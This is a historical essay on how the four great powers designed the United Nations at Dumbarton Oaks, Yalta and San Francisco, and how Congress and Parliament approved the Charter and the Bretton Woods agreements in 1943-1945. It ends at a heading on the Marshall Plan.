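Roosevelt's idea was simpler than anything his officials wrote. He wanted "four policemen", the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China, to suppress aggression wherever it appeared. The four would hold the real authority in an executive committee. Below them would be an advisory council that included some medium and smaller powers, and a general assembly where small countries could "blow off steam" (Roosevelt, quoted in Andrew Ehrhardt, *Dumbarton Oaks*, Engelsberg Ideas, 2024). The organization would have a single "moderator" instead of a secretariat.

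Officials kept the inner group of great powers and built a more conventional organisation around it, with an assembly, a council, a court and a secretariat. They also insisted on strong economic and social bodies. They considered but rejected an international police force, partly because Congress would have had to authorise its use. They revised the plan for another six months after Hull's outline of December 1943, and the United States sent it to the other three governments on 18 July 1944. The negotiators worked from this plan because it was more detailed than the others and already had the form of a constitution.

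### What London, Moscow and Chongqing wanted

The four governments had publicly committed themselves to a general international organisation on 30 October 1943, when the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers and China's ambassador signed a declaration in Moscow recognising the need for one "at the earliest practicable date". The National WWII Museum's *The 1945 San Francisco Conference and the Creation of the United Nations* describes the declaration as the first official document to express the idea explicitly.

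In 1940 and 1941 British planners, by contrast, came to see a world organisation as a way to commit the United States to Europe, since Germany might otherwise dominate the continent again. The Foreign Office first imagined regional organisations under a council of great powers, which it called a "Concert of the World". It gave up most of the regional scheme once it learned of the American plans, but it still wanted regional groups to be able to defend themselves without the council's approval. British officials also thought the council would work only if its leading members balanced one another, while Hull was telling audiences that the new organisation would end the balance of power.

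Soviet officials drew up their first substantial plan in the days after Stalin's return from the Tehran conference, at the end of 1943. Any member of the council could have blocked collective action. Dolff (2010), in *The Creation of the United Nations Organization*, disputes the older view that Stalin cared about little except the veto. Dolff used Soviet foreign ministry archives, and describes a government with fairly definite aims:

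- membership for all sixteen Soviet republics, to offset the number of capitalist states;
- an absolute veto over everything the organisation did;
- an international air force;
- a right for the council to make smaller states provide territory for bases;
- a remit confined to security.

According to Dolff, Stalin had accepted the organisation that Roosevelt described to him at Tehran and held to it, while the American plan kept growing to cover economic and social causes of war. Stalin thought the extra duties would distract the organisation from stopping a revived Germany.

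China's plan drew on its experience in the League, which had given it no effective help against Japan. The plan placed more weight on international law than the other three plans did, and it was the only one to call explicitly for the equality of states and races. American and British officials found it too idealistic. China agreed with Britain that a government should not vote on a dispute it was involved in, and with the Soviet Union that the organisation needed an air force.

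Despite these differences, all four plans had an assembly, a small council, a court and a secretariat. The governments could build on the League, which had already had versions of these bodies. They wanted to change its voting rule and strengthen its council.

### Six weeks at Dumbarton Oaks

On 21 August 1944, the four signatories of the Moscow declaration sent delegations to Dumbarton Oaks, a Harvard-owned mansion in Washington, and invited nobody else. Roosevelt's plan required the great powers to agree first. Alexander Cadogan, who led the British delegation, argued at the opening session that no system for keeping the peace would work unless they were united, but he denied that anyone wanted a "Great Power Dictatorship".

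China did not join the opening session because the Soviet Union refused to negotiate on equal terms with Chiang Kai-shek's government, which it regarded as an American project and not a great power. The Soviet Union was also still neutral in the war against Japan. The organisers therefore held two sets of talks. American, British and Soviet delegates met until 28 September, and the Chinese met the Americans and the British from 29 September to 7 October. Dumbarton Oaks (2017), the research institute that now occupies the house, reports that the hosts removed a signed photograph of the Polish pianist Paderewski from the grand piano in case it started an argument with the Soviet guests.

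China negotiated with Britain and the United States for nine days, after those two had spent 39 days in talks with the Soviet Union. It proposed that settlements of disputes should respect justice and international law, that the assembly should help to develop international law, and that the organisation should promote educational and cultural cooperation. Britain and the United States agreed to these three points, but the published proposals left them out. The Soviet Union later agreed to sponsor them, and the four governments presented them at San Francisco.

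The proposals, published on 9 October, already contained most of the organisation that exists today. France would take its permanent seat on the Security Council "in due course", and the General Assembly would elect the six temporary members for two years at a time. Every member state would have to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. The Council would depend for its military power on national forces promised in later agreements, which governments never concluded. The Assembly would control the budget and admit new states on the Council's recommendation, but it could not make recommendations on a security question while the Council was dealing with it. The Soviet delegation dropped its opposition to giving the organisation economic and social work, and the proposals included an Economic and Social Council of eighteen members.

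Charles Bohlen, an American diplomat whose memoir is quoted in *Dumbarton Oaks*, slightly overstated the progress of the talks when he wrote that they had settled everything except Security Council voting and the sixteen Soviet republics. The proposals also contained nothing about colonies and other dependent territories, and they left open whether the organisation would take over the League's court or found a new one.

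A disagreement over voting nearly ended the talks. Britain held from the start that a great power should not vote on its own disputes, and the Soviet Union insisted that it should. The Americans leaned towards the Soviet view until the British persuaded them otherwise. The three delegations completed the rest of the proposals without settling the question, and included a note that it was still under consideration.

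Other governments now saw the plan for the first time. The Polish government in exile observed that the new organization might have too much authority, whereas the League had had too little. Canadian and Australian officials told London that a great power should never keep its veto in a dispute to which it was a party. The sponsors could reply that the plan was only a draft. Dumbarton Oaks' *Preface to the 25th Anniversary Edition* describes it as a text for later discussion, on which nobody was yet asking for a vote.

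### The voting formula from Yalta

Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on the Security Council's voting rules at Yalta in February 1945. Each of the eleven members would have one vote, and any seven could decide a procedural matter. Every other decision would need seven votes, including those of all five permanent members, which gave each permanent member a veto. However, a member that was party to a dispute would have to abstain when the Council was trying to settle it peacefully.

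Under the compromise, a party to a dispute could not vote on measures to settle it peacefully, as Britain wanted, but the Soviet Union kept its veto over sanctions and force in all cases. If Iran complained to the Council that Soviet troops had refused to leave its territory, much as it did in 1946, the Soviet Union would be a party to the dispute and would have to abstain on proposals for a peaceful settlement. If Iran complained instead about a neighbour that the Soviet Union supported, the Soviet Union would not be a party and could veto those proposals too.

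| Step in the Council | Complaint against the Soviet Union | Complaint against a Soviet ally |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss the complaint and hear Iran | Soviet Union cannot block | Soviet Union cannot block |
| Order an investigation | Soviet Union must abstain | Soviet Union can veto |
| Recommend terms of settlement | Soviet Union must abstain | Soviet Union can veto |
| Impose sanctions or use force | Soviet Union can veto | Soviet Union can veto |

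Under the formula, a permanent member had more power to stop an investigation of its friends than of itself. But it could always stop the Council from acting against it, so the organisation could not be used to fight one of the five permanent members.

Stalin, who had asked for sixteen seats for the Soviet republics, settled for seats for Ukraine and Byelorussia in addition to the Soviet Union's own. The three leaders called a conference in San Francisco for 25 April to write a charter based on the Dumbarton Oaks proposals. China agreed to co-sponsor it. France agreed to attend but declined to sponsor proposals that others had written. Roosevelt died on 12 April, but Truman kept to the planned date.

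### Fifty delegations and two-thirds of the votes

The original list of participants for the San Francisco conference had 46 governments, including the four sponsors. The conference admitted Argentina, Ukraine and Byelorussia on 30 April, and Denmark in June after its liberation. Poland had signed the wartime declaration in 1942, but the sponsors could not agree on which Polish government to recognise. They therefore withheld its invitation, and the delegates left a space for its signature on the Charter.

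The conference assigned parts of the Dumbarton Oaks text to twelve technical committees, which reported to four commissions. Every delegation had a seat on all of them. The committees drafted in private. A secretariat of 1,058 people produced about half a million sheets of paper a day. The United States paid for the conference, which cost a little under $2 million.

Each delegation had one vote, and any question of substance required two-thirds of those present and voting. With all fifty voting, an amendment needed 34 votes, and 17 delegations could defeat it. The smaller states lost at least one widely backed proposal because of this rule. New Zealand wanted members to promise to resist collectively any act of aggression against any one of them, but its amendment fell short of two-thirds. In principle, 17 delegations could also have rejected an article that the sponsors had brought from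 Dumbarton Oaks. Those delegations would then have had to explain what should replace it, or the conference would have ended without a charter.

The conference opened on 25 April, but according to the U.S. Department of State's *Introductory note by the Editor*, work on the substance waited until 7 May for the four sponsoring powers' joint amendments. Delegates spent the first twelve days on ceremonies, speeches, membership and procedure while the four powers negotiated privately about what to propose. The department therefore counts only 51 days of debate.

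### The dispute over the veto

Few delegates thought they could abolish the veto, so they argued mostly about how far it extended. The committee on the Security Council's structure set up a subcommittee to clarify the Yalta formula, and on 22 May the subcommittee's members from non-sponsoring governments gave the sponsors 23 written questions. The sponsors took sixteen days to answer because they disagreed. Soviet delegates maintained that a permanent member could veto even the discussion of a dispute, and gave way only after Truman's envoy, Harry Hopkins, raised the matter with Stalin in Moscow.

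On 7 June the four sponsors issued a joint statement, which the United Nations yearbook prints in full. They conceded that no single member could prevent the Council from discussing a dispute. But they argued that almost any step beyond discussion might begin a "chain of events" that ended in military action. An investigation might worsen a dispute or oblige the Council to act on what it found. If a party ignored a recommendation, the Council could not just drop the matter. The great powers would have to supply most of the force for any military action, so they wanted a veto over every step after discussion.

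They also argued that the new rule reduced the number of states with a veto, since every member of the League's Council had been able to block a substantive decision. Their other argument was that the five permanent members could not act alone, because they needed two more votes to reach seven. Any five of the six elected members could therefore block a decision together.

Australia led the opposition. Its delegate reluctantly accepted that a great power could veto the use of force, but he thought no single power should be able to stop the Council from pursuing a peaceful settlement. He proposed that any seven members should be able to decide on such measures. The argument depended largely on whether the Council could recommend a solution without committing itself to impose one. Another committee at the conference had recorded that such recommendations did not bind the parties, which supports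 the Australian position. The League's record supports the sponsors' warning that a council soon loses its authority if it makes recommendations and then does nothing, but it does not show that one government should be able to block a recommendation.

The conference rejected the Australian amendment and adopted the Yalta formula unchanged. It did not formally accept the sponsors' statement as the official interpretation, which left one of the statement's more important claims uncertain: that a permanent member could also veto the preliminary decision on whether a matter was procedural.

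Several delegations said they would find the formula easier to accept if a later conference could revise it. The concession they won was mostly procedural. Two-thirds of the Assembly and any seven members of the Security Council could together call a review conference, and if none had met within ten years, the Assembly would have to consider holding one. No permanent member could veto the conference, but any change it recommended would still need ratification by all five.

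### What the smaller states changed

The most important amendment was about regional defence. The Dumbarton Oaks text allowed regional organisations but prohibited them from taking enforcement action without the Security Council's permission. Once the veto existed, the Soviet Union could stop the American republics from acting together against an attacker, and the United States could do the same to states elsewhere. Twenty American republics had met in Mexico City in February and March 1945 and asked for their own methods of settling disputes to continue in harmony with the new organisation. The British had wanted freedom for regional groups since early in the war.

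The committee on regional arrangements wrote a new paragraph, which became Article 51. It preserved an "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence" after an armed attack, until the Council had taken the measures necessary to restore peace. A state that used this right had to report to the Council at once but did not need its permission. The article began as protection for the inter-American system, but four years later the members of NATO used it as the legal basis for an alliance that worked without the Council.

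The smaller states also enlarged the General Assembly's role. Article 10 allowed the Assembly to discuss any matter within the scope of the Charter, including the powers of the other organs, and to make recommendations except on disputes the Security Council was already handling. The Assembly, which Roosevelt had seen as a place for letting off steam, also gained the right to examine the Council's reports.

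The 1944 proposals already included the Economic and Social Council. At San Francisco, delegates made it a principal organ and gave it much wider aims, including full employment, health, education and development. They also allowed it to consult private organisations and rejected amendments that would have given the great powers permanent seats on it. These terms were easier to grant than a change in the Security Council, because the Economic and Social Council could study, recommend and call conferences but could not compel anybody.

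It is harder to say which governments were responsible for the Charter's human rights provisions. The Dumbarton Oaks proposals mentioned human rights once, in the chapter on economic and social cooperation. On 5 May the four sponsoring powers proposed amendments that put respect for human rights "without distinction as to race, language, religion or sex" among the purposes of the organisation, and added a commission to promote them. The four powers were responding to other governments and to public pressure, but they submitted the wording to the committees as their own. *The Drafting of the Human Rights Provisions of the UN Charter* (2009) describes the result as a radical departure, because before the war almost no international standards had governed how a state treated its people. The delegates also recorded that nothing in the economic and social chapters would allow the organisation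 to intervene in a member's domestic affairs.

Other changes were small but clearly came from one delegation. Canada obtained a rule that a state outside the Council could vote on decisions about the use of its own troops, and it had the words "in due course" removed from the promise of a seat for France. Several governments insisted on adding "territorial integrity or political independence" to the ban on force. A committee also rejected the sponsors' joint proposal for four deputy secretaries-general, elected in the same way as the secretary-general.

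The delegates avoided argument on some matters by leaving them undecided. The Charter has no clause on withdrawal, only a declaration in the record that the organisation would not compel a state to stay. It also gives no one final authority to interpret it, because the committee responsible thought such a provision neither necessary nor desirable. Most delegates on the committee for the court wanted its jurisdiction to be compulsory, but they made it optional because some of them feared that fewer states would otherwise sign the Charter.

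### How much Washington controlled

Several facts support the claim that the United States ran the conference. Its draft had been the basis for the talks at Dumbarton Oaks. Secretary of State Edward Stettinius chaired the steering and executive committees and the private meetings of the great powers, and another American official, Alger Hiss, was the conference's secretary-general. The State Department's records contain minutes of 12 meetings of the "Big Four" and 29 of the "Big Five", after France joined them. The powers held these meetings alongside the official committees to agree on positions, which the American delegates then defended in the committees.

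Stephen Schlesinger reports in *Act of Creation* (2003) that American military codebreakers were reading the diplomatic cables of many of the delegations before and during the conference. Stettinius and his advisers could therefore learn what other governments had told their delegates, how strongly those governments objected to the veto and where they might yield. Schlesinger concludes that this helped the United States obtain the organisation it wanted.

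The interceptions gave Washington an advantage, but they do not show that it controlled the result. A government that can dictate a text has little need to know what the others think of it. Knowing the other delegations' instructions is most useful to a negotiator who still needs two-thirds of the votes, and it would have helped Stettinius make timely concessions as much as refuse them. He also needed Soviet consent for every joint amendment, which the interceptions could not secure. Truman had to send an envoy to Moscow to settle the meaning of a formula that Stalin had accepted four months earlier.

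The American position also had weaknesses. Campbell (1973), in *Masquerade Peace*, agrees that Roosevelt hoped to use the organisation to bring other nations to accept American political traditions, but argues that after Yalta the administration had committed itself so publicly that abandoning the plan seemed too politically damaging. Latin American delegations, which had about two-fifths of the votes at the conference, could exploit this. The United States had intended to place regional action under the Council, but had to accept an article that put self-defence outside the Council's control. Many American officials came to welcome the article.

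Dolff finds that the Soviet government was relatively successful too. It obtained three seats and a veto over enforcement and most other important decisions. It did not get the international air force, compulsory bases or security-only organisation it wanted. Dolff adds that Soviet inflexibility over Poland and over Latin American membership damaged the alliance on which the design depended.

Engelsberg Ideas concludes that the Charter remained "virtually the same" in its basic structure as the text that three governments had agreed the year before. This is true of the Security Council. The conference made almost no changes that would have let a majority overrule a permanent member, but it changed a good deal about what the organisation could discuss, study and encourage. The great powers therefore held control jointly, and their control over the veto rested on an open threat. On 7 June they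 said that the Yalta formula was "essential" if there was to be an organisation at all.

### Empire and the Charter

Mark Mazower's *No Enchanted Palace* (2009) argues that the United Nations continued an older imperial internationalism and that many of its designers expected it to preserve the great powers' position and the European empires. His leading example is Jan Smuts, the prime minister of South Africa. South Africa denied most of its people the vote because of their race, and its delegation submitted the draft on which the conference based the Charter's preamble, which reaffirms "faith in fundamental human rights".

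The arrangements for colonies strongly support Mazower's argument. At Yalta the three leaders had agreed that an international trusteeship system would cover only three kinds of territory: those already under League supervision, those taken from the enemy in the war, and any that a colonial power offered voluntarily. They had also agreed not to discuss particular territories at San Francisco. France could keep Algeria and Indochina outside the system, and Britain could keep out Nigeria and Malaya. Even a territory the League had supervised would enter only through a new agreement negotiated by the states "directly concerned".

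The governing states would hold half the seats on the Trusteeship Council. Areas designated "strategic" came under the Security Council, where the veto applied. This suited the United States, which wanted to keep the Pacific islands it was taking from Japan. Egypt proposed letting the General Assembly end a trusteeship by declaring the territory ready for independence, and transfer a territory if the governing state broke the terms. The conference adopted neither proposal. The sponsors also widened the protection for domestic affairs. The Dumbarton Oaks proposals had covered matters "solely" domestic under international law, whereas the Charter covers those "essentially" domestic. It does not mention international law as the test, which the delegates of Uruguay, Belgium and Peru regretted.

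One objection to this reading is that it attributes the views of some founders to all of them. Engelsberg Ideas criticises a related claim, that the American plans disguised a bid for world domination, arguing that Roosevelt's officials also had a strong internationalist motive. There is good evidence for that motive, but a sincere internationalist could still leave colonial rule in place.

The changes made in committee are a better answer to Mazower. On 16 May, the great powers and Australia submitted a working paper on trusteeship that mentioned only "self-government". The committee added "independence" as an aim for trust territories. It also dropped a description of colonial peoples as not yet able to stand by themselves in the modern world, and required every colonial power to send the secretary-general regular information on economic, social and educational conditions in its territories.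 Britain and France accepted a new duty to report to an outside body on all their colonies. The duty was weak, since they did not have to report on political conditions and nobody could punish a bad report.

Mazower is persuasive about what the leading governments intended in 1945, but he does not claim that their intentions lasted. He traces the change to 1946, when India brought South Africa's treatment of its Indian population before the General Assembly. Smuts, who had helped write the Charter's preamble, went to New York and argued that the matter was domestic. Just over two-thirds of the votes cast went against him.

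## How the agreements got through the United States Congress and other legislatures

The American delegates at Bretton Woods and San Francisco could sign the final texts, but only Congress could commit the United States to them. Officials had good reason to fear this step, because the Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. In 1919 and 1920 the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, which contained the League of Nations Covenant. Yoo notes in *Laws as Treaties?* that a majority of senators had supported the treaty.

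The two-thirds rule dated from 1787. *Treaties' End* (Hathaway 2008) gives two reasons for it. The framers expected a small Senate to advise the president secretly during negotiations, and the southern states wanted to stop the North from bargaining away their interests. James Wilson of Pennsylvania proposed giving the House of Representatives an equal part, and lost decisively. By the end of his second term, George Washington had almost stopped asking for the Senate's advice beforehand, and later presidents generally brought senators a finished text. Between 1943 and 1945, officials went back to consulting senators early.

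### Two resolutions in 1943

The House, which has no vote on treaties, acted first. J. William Fulbright, a new congressman from Arkansas, wrote a resolution of about fifty words favouring "international machinery with power adequate to establish and maintain a just and lasting peace", and American participation in it. According to Time's *U.S. At War*, the 14 Democrats and 11 Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in June 1943. The House passed it on 21 September by 360 votes to 29.

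Fulbright's text called for the Senate's concurrence, which the Senate did not give. *Senate Sidesteps Committing U.S.A. In Post-War Affairs*, a newspaper report from Washington, describes how a subcommittee shelved the resolution to write its own. Tom Connally of Texas, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to move cautiously, and some senators preferred to wait for the foreign ministers' conference in Moscow. *Time* magazine complained that the committee had already "drowsed" over its post-war resolutions for 28 weeks.

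A Senate subcommittee of eight, which included the Republican Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan, considered twelve proposals. One would have had Roosevelt call a convention to draft a constitution for an international government. The subcommittee settled on much vaguer wording, under which the United States would join other nations "in the establishment and maintenance of international authority with power to prevent aggression". Connally (1943), in *Declaratory of War and Peace Aims of the United States*, defended each term. He argued that "authority" could cover the League and the World Court as well as a new body, and that a list of particular powers would exclude any it omitted. The vagueness also let senators who disagreed about the design vote together. Connally assured them that they were "not agreeing in advance to ratify any treaty".

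The four powers issued the Moscow Declaration on 30 October, during the Senate's debate. On 3 November Connally added two paragraphs to his resolution. One repeated the declaration's promise of a general international organisation. The other stated that any treaty made to carry out the resolution would need the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Connally thought the second paragraph legally unnecessary, but some of his colleagues feared that the president might treat the resolution as ratification in advance. The Senate adopted the amended text by 85 votes to 5 on 5 November.

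Hull knew the outline of the resolution before he left for Moscow, and received the draft there by cable. Connally said that his committee had been in repeated contact with the State Department, and offered its Republican members as witnesses. In 1946 the American Historical Association described the Senate as echoing the declaration. That is true of the added paragraph, but Hull also had the Senate's draft while he was negotiating, so he had some idea of what the Senate would accept.

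Neither resolution was binding, and Connally conceded that one Senate could not commit the next. But after the second paragraph of his resolution, Roosevelt could hardly have tried to bring the United States into a peace organisation by simple majorities of the two houses.

### Vandenberg's bargain

After Dumbarton Oaks, the United States government began a vigorous campaign to win public support for the United Nations. Campbell points out that the campaign coincided with quarrels among the Allies over the liberated countries and the defeated Axis states. Americans criticised Soviet and British conduct, and isolationist opinion revived.

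In this setting, Vandenberg gave a speech on 10 January 1945 that made him famous as a convert from isolationism. In *American Foreign Policy* (Vandenberg, 1945), he said that he had always believed in American self-reliance, but that no nation could any longer make itself safe alone. "Our oceans have ceased to be moats," he told the Senate. He spent more of the speech than on this change of view complaining that the American government kept silent while the Soviet and British governments pursued their own aims, and he rebuked Roosevelt for making light of the Atlantic Charter at a press conference.

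Vandenberg also proposed a treaty among the major allies to keep Germany and Japan disarmed, under which the president could use force at once without returning to Congress. This was a large grant of power for an opposition senator to suggest. He meant the treaty to remove the Soviet Union's justification for its plans for its neighbours, which was its fear of another German attack. He was more guarded about the wider organisation. He wanted "maximum American cooperation", but only if it respected American interests and the Constitution, and if the other powers reciprocated.

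*Bipartisanship World war ii and its aftermath*, an encyclopaedia article, describes Vandenberg's speech as an offer to cooperate if the administration would be candid about its plans. The text of the speech supports this reading better than the story of a sudden conversion. Vandenberg had helped write the Connally resolution fourteen months earlier and had sponsored his own resolution on the post-war period.

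Connally and Vandenberg then served on the American delegation at San Francisco, where the government's publicity peaked. According to Origins' *The Signing of the United Nations Charter*, Vandenberg and John Foster Dulles, a Republican adviser to the delegation, were especially active on Latin American questions. They believed the Senate would insist on keeping traditional US influence in the region. The article on self-defence addressed that concern before the Charter reached Washington.

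### Six days of debate on the Charter

Truman, who had been a senator until that January, presented the Charter to the Senate in person on 2 July, six days after the signing (speech in Truman Library, 1945). The debate opened on 23 July, and that day a correspondent quoted in the Evening Post's *World Charter* (1945) expected an almost unanimous vote by the end of the week.

By then senators were also hearing from the public. Arthur Capper of Kansas put two letters from Presbyterian churches into the record as typical of many he had received. One congregation had voted to have its minister write. The other church's minister admitted that the Charter was imperfect, but wrote that the United States Constitution had also been imperfect when it was first signed.

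On 28 July the Senate approved the Charter by 89 to 2. The Southland Times' *Charter Ratified by U.S. Senate* (1945) reports that 53 Democrats, 35 Republicans and one Progressive voted in favour, while the Republicans William Langer and Henrik Shipstead voted against. With 91 senators voting, the Charter needed 61 votes. The Democrats alone would have been eight short, which is why Vandenberg's cooperation had mattered so much.

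The senators' most useful argument was about how to approve later agreements on troops for the Security Council, a decision they could put off. Some senators wanted every such agreement to go through as a treaty, with a two-thirds vote. The Congressional Record (1945) prints a message from Truman, sent from the Potsdam conference, that the Senate received on the day it voted on the Charter. He said he would ask Congress to approve any such agreement "by appropriate legislation", which meant a majority in both houses. Senators could therefore vote for the Charter knowing that Congress would have another say before American forces served under the Council. On 4 December the Senate approved full participation in the UN by 65 to 7, according to *This Day In History*. Congress never had to vote on an agreement to supply troops.

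### A statute instead of a treaty

The Fund and the Bank took a different legal route. The U.S. Treasury's draft bill (1945), dated 5 February, was already written as an ordinary act of Congress authorising the president to "accept membership" in both institutions. It needed a simple majority in each house.

In *Against Free-Form Formalism*, Golove (1998) calls this a congressional-executive agreement, to distinguish it from a treaty and from an agreement the president makes alone. The Constitution mentions only the treaty procedure. In *Is NAFTA Constitutional?*, Ackerman and Golove argue that the statutory alternative became legitimate through a great change in public opinion during and after the war, when many Americans partly blamed the two-thirds rule for what followed the rejection of Versailles. Laurence Tribe, a constitutional lawyer, replied that the text can only be read as making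 the treaty procedure exclusive and agreements of this kind unconstitutional.

The change was more gradual than a single constitutional moment. Hathaway finds that presidents turned to executive agreements in the late nineteenth century to trade tariff cuts with other countries, and that their use kept growing. The Treasury extended this familiar procedure from trade deals to permanent institutions. The Connally resolution did not clearly rule this out, because it required a treaty only for arrangements to prevent aggression and keep the peace.

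### The bankers and the Fund

The American Bankers Association and the leading New York bankers generally favoured the Bank but opposed the Fund as premature or undesirable. Mikesell, who had to answer them in public, grants that many of their questions were sensible. The bankers doubted that the Fund could get its money back, asked what the complicated rules on drawing and convertibility (the freedom to change one currency into another) meant, and worried that the Fund would interfere with their own foreign exchange business.

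Alan Sproul, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, added that the Fund could not work during the transition from war, which might last indefinitely. Most private bankers preferred a plan by the economist John Williams, under which the United States would make a large loan to Britain on condition that it made sterling convertible, and would leave the smaller currencies for later. The bankers' association proposed merging the Fund into the Bank and largely confining stabilisation loans to countries whose currencies were used in international trade.

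Senator Robert Taft of Ohio said more bluntly that lending through the Fund to poor and unstable countries was "pouring money down a rat hole", and that only private banks had the experience to lend abroad. He made good use of the differences between British and American accounts of the agreement. Keynes had told the House of Lords that the Fund was "the exact opposite of the gold standard", while White was telling Congress that it was consistent with a modern gold standard. Taft put Keynes's speech into the record.

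The Treasury answered with a speaking campaign from mid-1944 to mid-1945. Mikesell and a colleague toured the country twice, coast to coast, and addressed dozens of civic groups. He once learned at nine in the evening that he was to speak in Hartford, Connecticut, the next day, because Morgenthau, White and White's deputy had each passed on the engagement. He recalls the speeches as "litanies of unrealistic promises". The speakers promised exporters stable exchange rates and open markets, left out the exceptions, and almost always presented the Fund as a defence against a third world war. Roosevelt also made the connection with peace in his message to Congress of 12 February 1945.

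The Treasury had a weaker answer to the bankers' complaint about timing. Officials knew by 1944 that the two institutions could not meet the needs of the first years of peace, and they had no other plan to offer Congress.

### The compromise and the votes

The House committee considered the bill for 78 days and reached a compromise that left the Fund intact but put American policy towards it under closer supervision at home. A National Advisory Council would coordinate that policy, and one person would serve as American governor of both the Fund and the Bank. Eccles at the Federal Reserve Board had suggested the council, and in a U.S. Treasury letter of 9 June 1945 Morgenthau told him that the idea had "a great deal to do with" the Republican support. The concession also did not require any other government's agreement, because it changed only American arrangements.

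On the first day of the debate, Jesse Wolcott of Michigan, the committee's senior Republican, spoke in favour of the bill. Frederick Smith, an Ohio Republican, complained of the Treasury's "colossal propaganda program". Jessie Sumner of Illinois proposed an amendment under which the United States would join the Bank but not the Fund, which was close to what the bankers had wanted. *Debate and Vote on Bretton Woods Agreements Act* (1945), a summary by the Federal Reserve's research staff, records the reply that only members of the Fund could join the Bank. The House defeated her amendment by 120 to 18 and passed the bill on 7 June by 345 to 18.

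Mikesell attributes the Act's passage to party loyalty and to White's skill in associating the Fund with peace. Party loyalty cannot explain the House vote, in which 138 Republicans supported a Democratic administration's bill and only 18 opposed it. Time credited the Treasury's educational work, Speaker Sam Rayburn's management and the Republican leaders' second thoughts.

Taft led the resistance in the Senate on 19 July, proposing that members should not use the Fund until they had removed all their exchange restrictions on current transactions. Alben Barkley, the Democratic leader, objected that this would kill the bill, because the other governments would have to hold another conference. *Senate Debate on Bretton Woods Enabling Legislation* (1945), also by the Federal Reserve's staff, gives the vote against Taft as 53 to 23. Joseph Ball of Minnesota then offered a milder version, which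 would require the American governor to propose that members lose some or all of their access to the Fund if they still had restrictions three years after it opened. Vandenberg supported it, but it failed by 46 to 29. The Senate passed the bill by 61 to 16, the House accepted the Senate's changes the next day without debate, and the Act became law on 31 July.

| Date | Chamber and measure | Vote | What it committed Congress to |
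|---|---|---|---|
| 21 Sept 1943 | House, Fulbright resolution | 360–29 | A statement of opinion |
| 5 Nov 1943 | Senate, Connally resolution | 85–5 | A statement of opinion, with any treaty still to need two-thirds |
| 7 June 1945 | House, Bretton Woods bill | 345–18 | Membership of the Fund and the Bank |
| 19 July 1945 | Senate, Bretton Woods bill | 61–16 | The same, with amendments |
| 28 July 1945 | Senate, UN Charter | 89–2 | Ratification, with agreements on troops left for later votes |
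| 4 Dec 1945 | Senate, UN participation | 65–7 | Full American participation in the UN |

The Bretton Woods agreements won enough support in the final Senate vote to pass as a treaty, which would have required 52 of the 77 votes cast. But the choice of a statute may still have mattered. Under the treaty procedure, 26 of the 77 senators could have defeated the agreements, and 29 voted for Ball's amendment. If those 29 had held together, they could have demanded his condition, or something stronger, in return for their consent. They were too few to block a statute, which needed only a simple majority. Even that majority was not guaranteed. Congress enacted the Marshall Plan as a statute in 1948, but never approved the charter of the planned trade organisation.

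### Whose ratification mattered

The United Nations Charter could enter into force only after all five permanent members of the Security Council and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it. Any of the five could therefore block it, while a delay by Peru or Norway would have had little effect. Unlike the League of Nations, which started without the United States in 1920, the new organisation could not begin until the United States had ratified. The Senate's vote made the United States the first of the five to approve the Charter.

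To take effect, the Fund's Articles needed acceptance by governments holding 65 per cent of the quotas. They named no countries that had to accept, so each country's acceptance counted in proportion to its quota. Quotas totalled $8,800 million, so the threshold was $5,720 million.

| Governments staying out | Quotas left ($ million) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 7,600 | 86% |
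| Soviet Union and Britain | 6,300 | 72% |
| Soviet Union and United States | 4,850 | 55% |

Once the Soviet Union stayed out, the Fund could not exist without the United States. It could in theory have existed without Britain, but only if the other countries that stayed out had quotas totalling no more than $580 million. China's quota alone was $550 million, and countries that held their reserves in sterling might well have stayed out too.

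### Britain and the American loan

Parliament was unlikely to approve the agreements without American money. The United States had supplied Britain during the war through an aid programme called lend-lease, but ended it after the fighting stopped. Britain would have to compete with some forty other countries for the Fund's limited supply of dollars and did not expect to borrow from the Bank, so it had little reason to accept the Fund's obligations. American officials had meanwhile been telling audiences that the Fund would end discrimination against American exports, which it could hardly do if Britain stayed out.

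They had not told Congress about the loan. White testified to a Senate committee that Britain would not need one if Congress approved Bretton Woods. Mikesell suspects White was afraid of weakening the case for the Fund. Within two months after the Act became law, Keynes was in Washington asking for $6 billion, which he preferred to receive as a gift.

The negotiators agreed in December on a loan of $3.75 billion at 2 per cent interest, repayable in fifty annual instalments from 1951. The amount was a compromise between two American departments, but the conditions mattered more. Within a year of the agreement taking effect, Britain had to let countries in the sterling area convert the sterling they earned from current trade into any currency. The Fund's rules were much less demanding and gave Britain a transition period, but the loan conditions removed much of the benefit of that period.

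Many Labour and Conservative members of both Houses of Parliament opposed the commitment. Parliament debated the loan and the Bretton Woods agreement together, with the Fund's deadline at the end of the month. On 18 December Keynes told the Lords that the Americans had driven a hard bargain, but he defended both agreements. He argued that Britain could not keep living off the sterling balances of countries such as India and Egypt, and that it needed open trade to remain a commercial centre. Parliament approved both agreements, and the Fund's Articles came into force on 27 December.

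Britain took a real risk by accepting the Fund before Congress had approved the loan. In a poll of June 1946 only 10 per cent of Americans approved of the loan without qualification. Many had believed the Treasury's speakers, who had said that the Fund and the Bank would meet the world's needs. According to Voteview's *79th Congress > Senate > Vote 137*, a motion on 7 May 1946 to end the Senate's debate on the loan tied at 41 to 41. The New York bankers who had fought the Fund now supported the loan, which was close to what Williams had originally proposed. Vandenberg argued that the loan would help to resist Soviet influence in Europe, and Mikesell cites the historian Richard Gardner's view that worsening relations with Moscow did much to get it through Congress.

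### The Soviet refusal

The Soviet delegation had signed the Final Act at Bretton Woods and gave every sign that its government would join. White expected it to, and in March 1944 he had recommended a $5 billion loan to the Soviet Union. But Moscow did not join either institution, and Mikesell knew of no reason that it ever gave. He had no access to the Soviet side, but he believed that the decision was part of a general withdrawal from the capitalist countries, and that the Soviet government feared its officials might become disloyal if they worked with Western colleagues. The delegation's resistance to reporting gold holdings suggests a more practical objection as well.

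Because the Soviet Union did not join, the Fund had nearly 14 per cent less in resources than planned, but its Articles still took effect. Under the Charter's ratification rule, a Soviet refusal would have kept the United Nations from being created.

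## How the Marshall Plan was designed and launched in ten months

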